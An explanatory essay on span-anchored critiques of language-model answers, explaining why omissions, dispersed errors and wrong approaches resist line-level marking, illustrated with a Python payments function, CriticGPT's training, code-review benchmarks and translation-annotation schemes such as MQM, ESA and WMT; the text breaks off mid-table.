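# Flaws that span-anchored critiques cannot point to: omissions and whole-answer errors

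## What a span-anchored critique is, and which flaws have no span

A span-anchored critique ties each of its comments to a span, which is a continuous run of text in the work under review, such as a phrase, a sentence or a line of code. Teachers and editors have long marked drafts this way, and AI developers now use the same format when people or other AI models check what a language model has written. The critic is the person or model that writes the critique. The rater is the person who judges the answer, with or without a critique to help. Many flaws fit inside a span, but a missing step does not, because there is no text to highlight, and neither does a bad plan, because no single sentence contains it.

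Raters matter because developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. If a rater overlooks a flaw, training rewards it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that similar judgements are also used to evaluate and monitor models. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced a code-reviewing model called CriticGPT, explains that as answers become more accurate, the remaining mistakes become subtler and harder to spot.

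Critiques are supposed to help because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this idea on short summaries. People who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had noted the hidden flaw. Readers found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The paper's introductory example of a critique is about an omission. A summary of a story's setting should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

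### Why designers tie comments to spans

Model critics also invent problems, which is why *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls them imperfect aids to supervision. So the rater has to check the comments too, and a quotation shows where to look. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT to attach its comments to quotes from the answer.

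The measured gain in speed is modest. When Saunders and colleagues added supporting quotes to their critiques, people saved a little under a minute on a task that took about six minutes in related trials, but they found no more flaws. Highlighting the words that the critique and the text had in common saved almost as much time. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) reports a larger gain from having a program mark likely errors before the human annotators began. Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. Time per error fell more mostly because the assisted annotations contained about three times as many marked errors.

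Spans are also a compromise between detail and effort. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) wanted ordinary crowd workers to identify specific problems in machine-written news paragraphs. A general comment on the paragraph would have been too vague, and a more structured scheme too hard to learn. Workers marked the smallest span that contained a problem, then gave it an error type, a severity and an explanation. The researchers asked for the smallest span because they could widen a mark later but could not narrow it. Their ten error types include missing words, as a grammar error, but not missing content.

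The other attraction is that a program can compare two sets of spans. It counts the characters that both the critic and a reference annotator marked, then calculates precision and recall. Precision is the share of the critic's marked characters that the reference also marks, and recall is the share of the reference's marked characters that the critic also marks. Annotation can be automated too. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) estimated that crowd workers cost about $500 per thousand annotated texts, against $3.60 for one of the language models they tested. But agreement between models and people was only moderate, and the researchers judged about half of the models' annotations fully correct, a similar share to that for the human annotations they checked.

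Small units also make reference labels easier to collect, which is the reason Jain and colleagues give for having raters check single sentences for factual accuracy instead of whole responses. This is sensible for factual accuracy, but an answer can leave out what the user asked for even when every sentence passes the check.

### The formal definition

Kasner and colleagues define the task as follows. There is a text Y = ⟨y₁, …, yₙ⟩ to annotate, a set of categories C, a set of guidelines, and sometimes a source X, such as the original of a translation. Each annotation is a tuple ⟨s, e, c, r⟩:

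- s and e are the start and end positions of the span, both between 1 and n, with s < e;
- c is a category from C;
- r is a reason, which is optional.

The condition s < e rules out an empty span, a mark of zero length at the point where text is missing. The paper gives the length of a span as e − s + 1, counting the characters at both ends. For the length to be zero, e would have to equal s − 1, so the span would end before it started. Other definitions leave out the character at position e, which makes the length e − s. Zero length then needs e = s, and the condition forbids that too. (Read strictly, the paper's version also excludes spans of one character, such as a lone wrong digit. That is presumably a slip.)

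Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, allow empty spans by requiring only that 1 ≤ b ≤ e ≤ n + 1, where b is the start and the character at e lies outside the span. When b = e, the annotation marks a gap between two characters. They needed empty spans because some of the errors in a set of learners' essays were missing words.

Many systems ask a language model to report an error by quoting the faulty text, but missing text can't be quoted. For those systems, Semin and colleagues told the model to quote the token (a word or punctuation mark) just before the gap, and their software then moved the mark forward. They also had to change the scoring. An empty span covers no characters, so it would add nothing to precision or recall, and a critic that found every missing word would score the same as one that found none. The researchers therefore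 counted each empty span as one unit and gave credit only when the critic's position exactly matched the reference position.

### Local errors and the other kinds

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) tells annotators to mark the shortest span that someone would have to replace to make the statement correct, which is a useful test of how local an error is. The length of that span depends on the correction. Suppose a summary of a hospital stay reports an endoscopy that never happened. If the patient had some other procedure, the annotator marks only the name of the endoscopy. If the patient had no procedure at all, the annotator must also mark the verb "performed", because no other name would make the sentence true.

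The same test separates the flaws that concern us here:

- A **local error** goes away when someone replaces one span.
- An **omission** is something the answer should contain and does not, such as a step or a requirement from the request. The repair inserts text and need not replace any.
- A **dispersed error** is one error whose evidence lies in several separate places, and the repair has to reach all of them.
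- A **wrong approach** is a flaw in the plan of the answer, which no change to a single part would repair.

Everything on the list except the omission is a commission, something wrong that the answer does contain.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that reads a payments file and totals the payments for each customer. It should skip refunds, and stop if a row is malformed. The file has four columns: customer name, account number, type and amount. Some customers share a name, and some hold several accounts. The company keeps a separate table of which account belongs to whom. A model answers:

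```python
 1  import csv
 2
 3  def total_payments(path):
 4      totals = {}
 5      with open(path, newline="") as f:
 6          for row in csv.DictReader(f):
 7              if row["type"] == "refund":
 8                  continue
 9              name = row["customer_name"]
10              amount = float(row["amount"])
11              old = totals.get(name, 0.0)
12              totals[name] = old - amount
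13      return {n: float(t) for n, t in totals.items()}
```

Line 12 subtracts each payment when it should add it. Changing the minus to a plus cures that, so the error is local.

The function never checks for malformed rows, which is an omission. Line 10 happens to fail if the amount is not a number. But if someone typed an amount as 1,000.00 without quotation marks, the comma splits it into two fields, and the function reads the amount as 1 and continues.

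Storing money as floating-point numbers is a dispersed error in this program, occurring on lines 10, 11 and 13. Binary floating-point numbers cannot hold most decimal fractions exactly, so totals can drift by tiny amounts. Switching only line 10 to Python's exact decimal type makes the program crash when line 12 mixes the two types. Switching both lines 10 and 11 gives exact totals, but line 13 turns them back into floating-point numbers.

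Finally, the function groups payments by name, so two customers called Maria Silva share one total. Grouping by account number would also fail, because one customer may hold several accounts. The function needs the ownership table, which means adding an argument and a lookup step and grouping by a different key, so this flaw counts as a wrong approach. If the file had contained a customer number, changing one column name on line 9 would have fixed the same mistake, and it would have counted as local.

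### Five ways to record a flaw without a natural span

If a format requires spans, the critic has to improvise when a flaw has none. A **stand-in span** is existing text to which the critic attaches a comment about something absent or general. An **empty span** marks the place where text is missing. A **source-side mark** highlights the part of the request or source text that the answer fails to cover. A **whole-answer span** covers the entire answer. An **answer-level label** is a comment, category or score for the answer as a whole, with no span. The table applies each to the payments function.

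| Method | Wrong sign (local) | No row check (omission) | Floating-point money (dispersed) | Grouping by name (wrong approach) | What the method loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in span | Not needed: "- amount" on line 12 is a natural span | Line 10, which reads the amount | Line 10, with lines 11 and 13 named in the comment | Line 9 | The true place or extent of the flaw; sound text may look faulty |
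| Empty span | Unsuitable: the wrong character is present | Between lines 6 and 7 | Unsuitable: there is no gap to mark | After "path" on line 3, where an argument is missing | The content and size of what is missing; credit under ordinary overlap scoring |
| Source-side mark | "totals the payments" | "stop if a row is malformed" | None: the request does not mention number types | "for each customer" | The place in the answer; any requirement that the user left unstated |
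| Whole-answer span | Lines 1–13 | Lines 1–13 | Lines 1–13 | Lines 1–13 | All location; smaller marks barely count in the score |
| Answer-level label | "Arithmetic error" | "Incomplete" | "Unsuitable number type" | "Wrong approach" | Location, and with it the quick check and the overlap score |

Stand-in spans are probably the most common of these, partly because they need no new mechanism. For example, Kasner and colleagues use the category "Misleading" for a statement that is technically true but leaves out important information, so the annotator marks that statement. This works when the omission distorts a nearby sentence. It works less well for the row check, where one critic might choose line 6 and another line 10. Both would be right, but a program would score them as disagreeing. For the dispersed error, a critic who marks all three lines records three errors when there is only one.

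Empty spans work well for grammar because a missing comma usually has one correct position. But the missing row check could go at the top of the loop, just before line 10, or in a separate pass over the file. If two critics both correctly noticed that it was missing but chose different positions, the exact-position rule would give them no credit for agreeing.

Marking omissions in the source has worked better, at least where the source is a definite list of contents. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024), annotators labelled each item in a structured data source as mentioned, omitted or distorted in the generated text. For summaries, Saunders and colleagues tried requiring a highlight in the original passage for complaints about coverage and a highlight in the summary for complaints about accuracy. Some translation evaluation schemes have a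 separate field for omissions. A user's request contains much less to mark than a passage or a data table, and it rarely states everything that a competent programmer would take for granted.

A span that covers the whole answer is valid in the format but distorts the span score. The payments function has about 400 characters. If the reference contains a single whole-answer span, a critic that marks only the eight characters "- amount" gets a recall of about 2%, even though it has correctly found the wrong sign. An answer-level label avoids this because it isn't counted in the span score. Kasner and colleagues support this approach in their limitations section, where they say that span annotation is poorly suited to omissions and overall style and recommend combining it with other methods.

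### Three separate questions

The span-anchored format is sometimes the reason a critique misses a flaw of this kind, but three questions need separate answers in every case.

A baseline prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) requires a model to report each translation error as text copied exactly from the translation, and to return an empty list if there are no errors. If the translation drops a sentence but is otherwise perfect, the model can either report correct words as an error or return the empty list, which is also the correct output for a flawless translation. Better reading by the model would not fix this, because the format cannot express the omission. For dispersed errors, the limit may lie in the research as much as in the format. OpenAI said that its work on CriticGPT covered errors "that can be pointed out in one place" and left dispersed ones for later.

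Critics miss flaws even when the format lets them describe those flaws. In the misleading-summary experiment, unassisted readers could write whatever they liked but found the hidden flaw only 27% of the time. Saunders and colleagues also found that their summarisation models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at stating what was wrong with the bad ones, and larger models did not close the gap. But model assistance increased complaints about missing information more than any other category, so critics can find omissions when the format allows it.

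A correct, well-placed comment may still not change a rater's judgment, and a rater may also rely too much on whatever the critique shows. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on an AI assistant when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and less so when it displayed only search results and evidence. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that shows people the evidence behind a web-browsing agent's answer, and raises a related worry that the tool might miss important evidence and people might trust its selection anyway. In its user study, people judged wrong answers correctly 67.9% of the time with the tool and 60.7% without it, though the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about evidence displays in general, but the figures for wrong answers don't separate out the cases where the display lacked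 the decisive evidence.

In practice the answers are hard to distinguish. In the translation study with pre-marked errors, annotators rarely added a mark to a passage that the program had left unmarked. This could mean that the program misses little, which is the paper's interpretation, or that the annotators had stopped looking for errors in those passages.

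## CriticGPT and code review: comments tied to lines of code

Code suits span-anchored critique better than most kinds of text because it comes in numbered lines, many bugs sit on a single line, and programmers already review each other's work by commenting on lines. CriticGPT therefore shows the format in favourable conditions. The model is now outdated, since OpenAI built it from GPT-4 and current models are far stronger. But McAleese and colleagues described its training in enough detail to trace where quotes enter the process and how they might affect critiques of flaws that can't be tied to a line.

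### Planting bugs by editing code

The researchers started with questions and answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline, choosing answers that were at least half Python. They kept only the largest block of code in each answer and dropped the rest, including any explanation. This already hid some omissions. If ChatGPT had forgotten to warn the user about something, nobody could tell from the code alone.

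Contractors then planted bugs by editing the code. In one example, a function should return n separate empty lists. The contractor replaced `[[] for _ in range(n)]` with `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but produces n references to a single list, so a change made through one appears in all of them. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. Contractors also had access to a critic model, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler.

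A bug planted this way has a known location because the contractor typed it in. A contractor can also plant a bug by deleting code, such as a check for bad input, and then knows what is missing but has no text to quote. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Wrong approaches were probably rarer than deletions, since planting one would usually mean rewriting the program. The programs were also short, averaging about 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which left little room for an error to spread.

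Planting bugs gave contractors a known bug to judge critiques against, and they agreed with each other much more often than when they judged critiques of unedited code. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that noisier ratings were the cause. But what the critic learns then depends on which kinds of bug people plant. According to the paper's appendix, reinforcement learning taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. If omissions and wrong approaches were among those types, CriticGPT learned to skip them because of its training data, and a different comment format would not have helped.

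The second test set, of bugs that ChatGPT made by itself, has a similar bias. It contains answers that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear issue, so it leaves out flaws that raters tend to overlook. On this set, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

### How the search rewards quotes

All the models in the study received the same prompt, which the researchers had adjusted by hand partly to make ChatGPT follow the quote-and-comment format more often.

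Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. It raised fewer false alarms but also missed more. To get longer critiques without too many invented problems, the researchers added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how highly contractors would rank a critique. The search works like this:

1. The software starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to begin by quoting some of the code. The critic writes four versions.
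2. The software keeps the two versions that the reward model scores highest.
3. It deletes the last paragraph of each version if that paragraph contains no quotation. Then it adds another opening marker, and the critic writes four continuations of each.
4. It repeats the selection and continuation until there have been four rounds.

The first round gives four critiques and the other three give eight each, which makes 28. From these the software picks the critique with the highest value of

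rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights,

where rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of quoted sections. The researchers tried four values of the modifier, which gave averages of two to five quoted sections per critique. Their default gave four.

The payments function from the previous section, with its four flaws, shows how the formula affects a general comment. The scores below are invented.

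| Critique | Comments with a quote | Comment without a quote | rm_score | Total, modifier 0.5 | Total, modifier 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong sign; floating-point money; "old" is a vague variable name | None | 1.2 | 1.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.7 | 1.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 |
| B | Wrong sign; no row check (quoting line 10) | Grouping by name merges different customers | 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 | 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.9 |
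| C | As B, plus the grouping comment, now quoting line 9 | None | 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.0 | 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.1 |

The reward model scores critique B, which identifies the most serious design flaw, higher than critique A. With a modifier of 0.5, A still wins because its complaint about a variable name includes a quote and B's complaint about the design does not. With a modifier of 0.3, the two would tie. Critique C makes the same points as B but beats both because it attaches the design comment to a stand-in span.

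A comment without a quote can still raise a critique's score through the first term, since the reward model learned from contractors' overall rankings and might well score B higher because of its general comment. But that comment adds nothing to the count of quotes. The practical effect depends on how large real reward scores are relative to the modifier, and the paper's results don't isolate it. The researchers seem to have counted quotes because they wanted to control length and the count was a convenient measure of it.

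Step 3 is stricter in principle, because it deletes an unquoted closing paragraph whatever the paragraph contains. The rule seems meant to remove filler, since all three published samples end with an unquoted remark that the issues above need fixing. But it would also delete a closing paragraph that objected to the whole design, unless the critique containing it won the final selection without being extended.

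The samples also show the critic reporting omissions. In one, a user had asked for functions to encrypt and decrypt a string, and CriticGPT commented that there was no error handling if the text could not be encoded. It attached the comment to the line that does the encoding. So the critic could report missing code in this format, at least where there was a related line nearby to attach the comment to.

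### What the contractors judged and what they added

Contractors rated each critique on several seven-point scales without knowing who or what had written it. The comprehensiveness scale covered whether the critique had missed any "clear and severe problems". Its wording does not mention lines or quotes, so a contractor could mark a critique down for ignoring a missing check or a bad plan. But if the contractor overlooked the flaw too, the critique could still get full marks. Contractors agreed with each other less on comprehensiveness than on whether a critique had caught a particular known bug.

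In another experiment, contractors wrote critiques, taking a median of about 50 minutes per answer. Some started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often kept a comment unchanged or removed it, and less often edited one or added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.

The contractors may have added few comments because they worked through the list in front of them and stopped looking for anything else, a risk that studies of computer-marked mammograms have tested more directly. They may also have had little to add. Contractors without assistance also wrote few comments, and McAleese and colleagues say that people caught fewer bugs than the models mainly because their reviews were short. I would therefore not read much into the low number of additions.

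McAleese and colleagues did not compare anchored with unanchored critiques, which is the comparison that would matter most here, so their results are no evidence either way about the effect of the quotes. They also did not study dispersed errors.

One side experiment came closer to testing flaws that have no specific location in the code. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming-competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a model's critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run the code. Nobody had planted these failures by editing, so some of the failing programs presumably took the wrong approach. The critiques did not help significantly. The researchers attribute this to having sampled many solutions to find difficult pairs but only one critique per solution. That explanation is plausible and does not depend on the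 critiques being tied to quoted code.

### Free-text critiques and missing content

Two years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had trained models to critique short summaries without requiring quotes. They told their labellers to make one specific point per critique and to avoid remarks such as "This answer could be better". For part of the data, labellers sorted critiques into categories, including coverage, which meant that the summary lacked relevant information from the passage. Most of the model's critiques in the assistance experiment were about coverage.

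In one randomly chosen sample, the summary was a single sentence saying that the story was about a world with an eighth day. Five of the model's six critiques named something that the summary should or could have mentioned. A labeller accepted the suggestion that it could mention "the Transitioners" but rejected two others that said nearly the same thing, perhaps only because they were duplicates. A summary leaves out almost everything in the original, so a critic can always name something missing. Free text makes omissions easy to report, but it doesn't make it easier to decide whether the missing material belonged in the summary.

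CriticGPT and the earlier critics differed in their tasks, models and training methods, so comparing them can't show that CriticGPT's quotes suppressed complaints about omissions that the earlier critics were free to make. The earlier critics reviewed summaries, which often fail by leaving things out, whereas most of CriticGPT's training examples failed because a contractor had inserted a bug.

The closest thing to a test of anchoring is an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which adding supporting quotes to critiques did not help readers find more flaws. Those quotes could come from the original passage as well as the summary, so a critique about missing content could quote what the summary had left out. CriticGPT could quote only the answer, a restriction the experiment did not test.

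### Line comments in ordinary code review

Programmers usually review code in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. The review tool displays the change as a diff, a listing of the removed and added lines. On GitHub, a reviewer can attach a comment to one or more lines of the diff or write a general comment on the whole pull request. A line comment starts a thread beside the code that people can later mark as resolved, while a general comment joins the main conversation and can't be marked as resolved.

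A diff shows deleted lines, so reviewers can attach comments to some omissions, such as a deleted check for malformed rows. Language models, however, have scored poorly at noticing lines deleted from code changes. If nobody ever wrote the check, neither side of the diff has a line to comment on.

Beller and colleagues found that 75% of code reviewers' comments concerned maintainability and 25% concerned functional problems, according to *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025). *RubberDuckBench* (2026) sorted 100 comments in each of three programming languages and found that between 23% (Java) and 49% (Python) required reasoning about how the program runs. The rest discussed the specification or suggested shallow edits.

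Maintainability comments are not always trivial, and some address the plan of a change, even though a comment box beside every line invites remarks about that line and the plan has no line of its own. The usual classification puts comments on the "solution approach" under maintainability (many of these studies call it "evolvability"), so a comment that the whole approach is wrong may count toward the 75%. In a survey that the 2025 paper describes, practitioners ranked comments on the solution approach among the five most useful types.

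Data from an AI reviewer also suggest that attaching comments to lines of code is not enough to make them minor. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used reviewing tool, in 239 software projects. Every comment was attached to the code, yet 75.9% concerned functional problems and only 24.1% evolvability, roughly the reverse of the figures for human reviewers.

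This evidence is limited because the researchers counted only comments that had received a reply from a developer, about 9% of the CodeRabbit comments they had collected, and a language model did most of the sorting. The figures also cover only the comments' topics, not their accuracy. Developers rejected 56.3% of the counted comments, most often because the supposed problem did not exist. Anchoring comments to lines of code might still push human and AI reviewers in the same direction, even if they start from different points.

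Data selection could also make reviewers seem to miss larger problems. Lin and colleagues left out general comments, which suited their purpose. But if a reviewer objects to the design in a general comment and makes three minor points in line comments, a dataset of line comments contains only the minor points. A proper test, which none of these studies ran, would plant flaws of each kind in the same pull requests and randomly assign reviewers to write line comments, general comments or both.

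### How much of it is about missing code?

This question cannot be answered from the field data, because the standard categories mix missing code with faulty code. The largest class in the CodeRabbit study, at 43.3%, covers functionality that is "missing or implemented incorrectly". *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) uses the same definition. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) comes a little closer to separating the two, with one class for missing or insufficient checks and another for requests to add or improve tests, but the first class still includes insufficient checks, which are existing code that a reviewer can highlight.

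Individual comments show that reviewers do raise omissions beside existing lines. In one case from Lin and colleagues, CodeRabbit commented on a new function that did not handle errors from a remote service, and proposed the lines to insert. A suggested edit like this works as an empty span with the missing text filled in, so the developer can see exactly what to add and where. The developer rejected it, replying that the prototype was not meant to have error handling yet. The comment was in the right place, and the disagreement was over whether the code should have been there.

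Reviewers can also draw on code outside the change they are reviewing. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) examined 92,042 comments on AI agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. One reviewer wrote only that the agent should use a particular helper function, which was in a file the agent had not touched. Someone reading only the changed lines could not have known that the function existed.

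### Whether benchmarks score the location

The many benchmarks for AI code reviewers differ in how they treat comments that aren't tied to a line. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) lists locating an issue as a separate task, mostly at the level of single lines. One of its measures is intersection over union, which is the number of lines that both the model and the reference marked, divided by the number that either marked. A general comment has no lines to include in this calculation.

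Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CR-Bench*, use a more forgiving location score:

location = 0.70 × file + 0.15 × line + 0.15 × hunk.

The file part is 1 for the right file and 0 otherwise. The line part is 1 for an exact match, falls by 0.1 for each line of distance up to five, and is 0.1 beyond that. The hunk part is normally 1 for the right hunk and 0 for another. Suppose the reference comment about the missing row check is on line 6 of the payments function and a model comments on line 10, in the same hunk. The location score is 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.94, so choosing a different stand-in line lowers the score by only 0.06.

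The benchmark then averages this score with a measure of wording similarity and counts a match if the result passes a threshold. A comment that names no file scores zero for the file and presumably zero for the line or hunk, so its average could not exceed 0.5 even if its wording matched the reference exactly. In a separate part of the benchmark, models judge the quality of the review, and a general comment can still earn credit there.

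Guo and colleagues also removed some comments about omissions before scoring. They treated review comments that only asked for tests or documentation as noise, reasoning that they were unlikely to lead to a revision of the code under review. That may be reasonable for their purpose, but a model gets no credit in the matching score for noticing a missing test.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about lines. A comment counts as correct only if its lines overlap those of the reference comment and a language model judges that both raise the same concern. Under this rule, the comment on line 10 would not match the reference on line 6. A comment with no lines can never count as correct, so it would lower the reviewing model's precision just as a false alarm would.

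Their reference comments show that a comment attached to a line can be about much more than that line. About half of the 1,505 comments require knowledge of the rest of the file or of other files. One is attached to the three lines of `cleanup()`, which a developer had declared but left empty. If the developer had forgotten the function entirely, there would have been no such lines to mark.

In Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, the restriction comes earlier, in the instructions.

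The prompt limits each model to issues it can trace to a specific line, so a criticism of the overall plan must be attached to some line or left out. A language model then checks whether each comment raises the same underlying issue as a human reviewer's comment, in the same file or area. The best of eight models, all since superseded, found 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The prompt can't explain most of the misses, because about two thirds of the pull requests in the full dataset are classed as having an issue visible in the changed lines. Kumar's example of that class is an omission, in which the code handles positive error values but not negative ones.

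Other benchmarks do not need a location. *Sphinx* (2026) counts how many checklist items a review mentions, so a general comment could satisfy an item such as "stop if a row is malformed". *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses tests generated from human reviews. A test for the payments function could supply a malformed row and confirm that the program stops, wherever the programmer put the check. Tests work well for missing behaviour, but they are little use for a design that works today and will be hard to maintain.

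*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge whether a review identifies a known defect. Even the strongest systems found only about a third of these defects. That is close to Kumar's result, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the two benchmarks use different code and different models. The newer figure suggests that AI reviewers miss most known defects even when they are scored on identifying the problem rather than marking the right line.

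## Machine translation: recording text that is missing

The source text sets out nearly everything a translation should contain, so omissions are disputed less than in code review, where reviewers often disagree about whether a missing check belonged in the program. Researchers have been marking translation errors span by span for over a decade and have tried most of the five ways of recording a flaw without a natural span. Much of this work takes place around the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions, called shared tasks, where research groups test their systems on the same texts.

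An invented sentence pair will show how the conventions differ. The German source, "Nehmen Sie morgens nach dem Essen zwei Tabletten", means "Take two tablets in the morning after eating". The translation is "Take three tablets in the morning." The wrong number is a local error, and the missing "nach dem Essen" ("after eating") is an omission.

### MQM: a mark on the source

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a catalogue of translation errors from which each project picks the types it needs. The MQM Community Group's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types* (2018) lists over 100 types and defines an omission as content that is in the source but missing from the translation.

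Two of its examples show how narrow this definition is. In the first, a source text warns against doses above 200 mg and the translation drops the "not". Only a negation is missing, but the catalogue lists the error under mistranslation, presumably because the remaining text is now false. In the second, a translated service manual lacks a step that the reader needs. This counts as an omission only if the original manual had the step; otherwise the flaw belongs to a separate type, "incomplete procedure". Many of the missing steps in a chat model's answers are of this second type, because there is usually no source text to compare the answer with. The conventions below deal with omissions from a source.

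In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) turned the catalogue into an annotation procedure. Professional translators highlight each error and give it a category and a severity. For an omission, they may highlight the missing text in the source. In the example, the annotator highlights "three" in the translation as a major mistranslation and "nach dem Essen" in the source as a major omission. A major error normally adds 5 points to the penalty and a minor one adds 1, so the translation's penalty is 10 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst possible).

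The length of the highlight does not affect the penalty. This suits omissions, since a mark on the source counts as much as a mark on the translation. But a missing phrase and a missing paragraph each receive a 5-point penalty if the annotator rates both as major.

Some later guidelines are stricter about where to mark omissions. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) reproduces the instructions it used for its own annotations, which include always marking omissions in the source. People can place such marks very consistently. In *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023), a second annotator relabelled a tenth of the data without seeing the first labels, and exact-match agreement was 0.97. This is good evidence that a source-side mark has a definite place. It is weaker evidence that people notice omissions unprompted, because these annotators had passed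 an entrance exam and knew they were looking for omissions.

### ESA: a word that stands for the missing text

MQM needs trained experts, who are expensive. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, proposed a simpler method, known as ESA, in which annotators highlight errors and grade them as minor or major without choosing a category. All highlights go in the translation, because the researchers wanted a method that would also work for audio and video. The software therefore prints an extra word after each translation, and annotators highlight that word if something is missing:

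```text
Take three tablets in the morning. [MISSING]
```

Here the annotator would highlight "three" and "[MISSING]". The extra word avoids the main drawback of a stand-in span, which is that it makes correct text look faulty. It may also remind people to check for omissions. Language models, too, find deletions more easily when a placeholder marks the gap. But the mark records only how serious the omission is, not what is missing or where it belongs.

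After marking the errors in a segment, which can range from a sentence to a paragraph, the annotator gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. In the tutorial, "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" ("The dog ran outside") is translated as "The walked outside", and the trainee has to mark the missing word "dog" as a major error and set the score to 5. Another tutorial item, "The dog stayed inside", also has one major error but gets 20. A formula that only counted errors by severity would give both translations the same score.

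In the study, annotators gave lower scores to segments with more marks for missing text. The correlation was −0.45, compared with −0.52 for major errors and −0.20 for minor ones.

The overall score also helps with errors that need more than one mark. One translation rendered "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data, "habe … eingegeben". Correcting it to "bin … eingetreten" changes two separate words, so the annotator marked two spans for a single mistake. Adding up the marks counts the mistake twice, while a person giving an overall score can count it once. Kocmi and colleagues found that these direct scores agreed better with an independent MQM evaluation than scores calculated from the same annotators' spans did. The correlations were 0.227 against 0.170 in one round and 0.250 against 0.236 in another. The second gain is small, but both results support combining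 spans with an answer-level score.

### Tagged Span Annotation: an empty pair of tags

Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, had a language model copy out the translation and put numbered tags around each error. For an omission, the model inserts a pair of tags with nothing between them, which is an empty span:

```text
Take <v0>three</v0> tablets in the morning<v1></v1>.

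0: major, accuracy/mistranslation
1: major, accuracy/omission
```

This keeps the position, which ESA loses. The position is not unique, though, because "after eating" could also go straight after "tablets".

Tags suit language models partly because models are bad at counting characters. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, asked four models to give the start and end positions of each error and to quote the text. For every model, at least 80% of the positions did not match the text it had quoted.

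Yeom and colleagues compared three output formats on OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Tags reached an F1 of 0.27, character positions 0.23 and quotations 0.20. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. On GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, tags did slightly worse than quotations.

None of this shows whether the empty tags helped with omissions. Yeom and colleagues used the official WMT 2025 scorer for this type of data, which ignored any omission that the human annotators had marked as missing text, so finding those omissions could not raise a system's score.

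### WMT 2026: a separate field

For its 2026 task on error detection, WMT (2026) took omissions out of the list of spans. Its rules, like Kasner and colleagues' definition, do not allow empty spans. Because annotators mark only the translation, each system reports missing content in a separate field, which can be null, minor or major. The example becomes:

```json
"errors": [{"start": 5, "end": 10, "severity": "major"}],
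"omission": "major"
```

The field is an answer-level label that has one value for the whole segment. A segment may contain several sentences, so a system that detects three missing phrases can report only that something is missing and how serious the omission is.

WMT evaluates each submission in three ways, unless the participants opt out of the second and third. The main measure compares spans and is a version of one that Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, proposed under the name MPP. It pairs each predicted span with at most one reference span, and the two must share at least one character. If they share k characters, the pair earns

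- k ÷ (length of the predicted span) towards precision;
- k ÷ (length of the reference span) towards recall.

The final precision and recall are averages over spans. WMT weights a minor error a quarter as much as a major one and reduces the credit if the severities differ.

The second measure is a quality score, which WMT calculates by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0. The third measure is a yes-or-no label for whether the segment is free of errors.

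WMT's task description leaves unclear whether the omission field counts in any of these. The table applies the description's literal wording to a system that reports a major omission and no spans.

| Measure | What WMT describes as counting | Effect of the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Span matching | Pairs of spans that share characters | None, since there are no characters to share |
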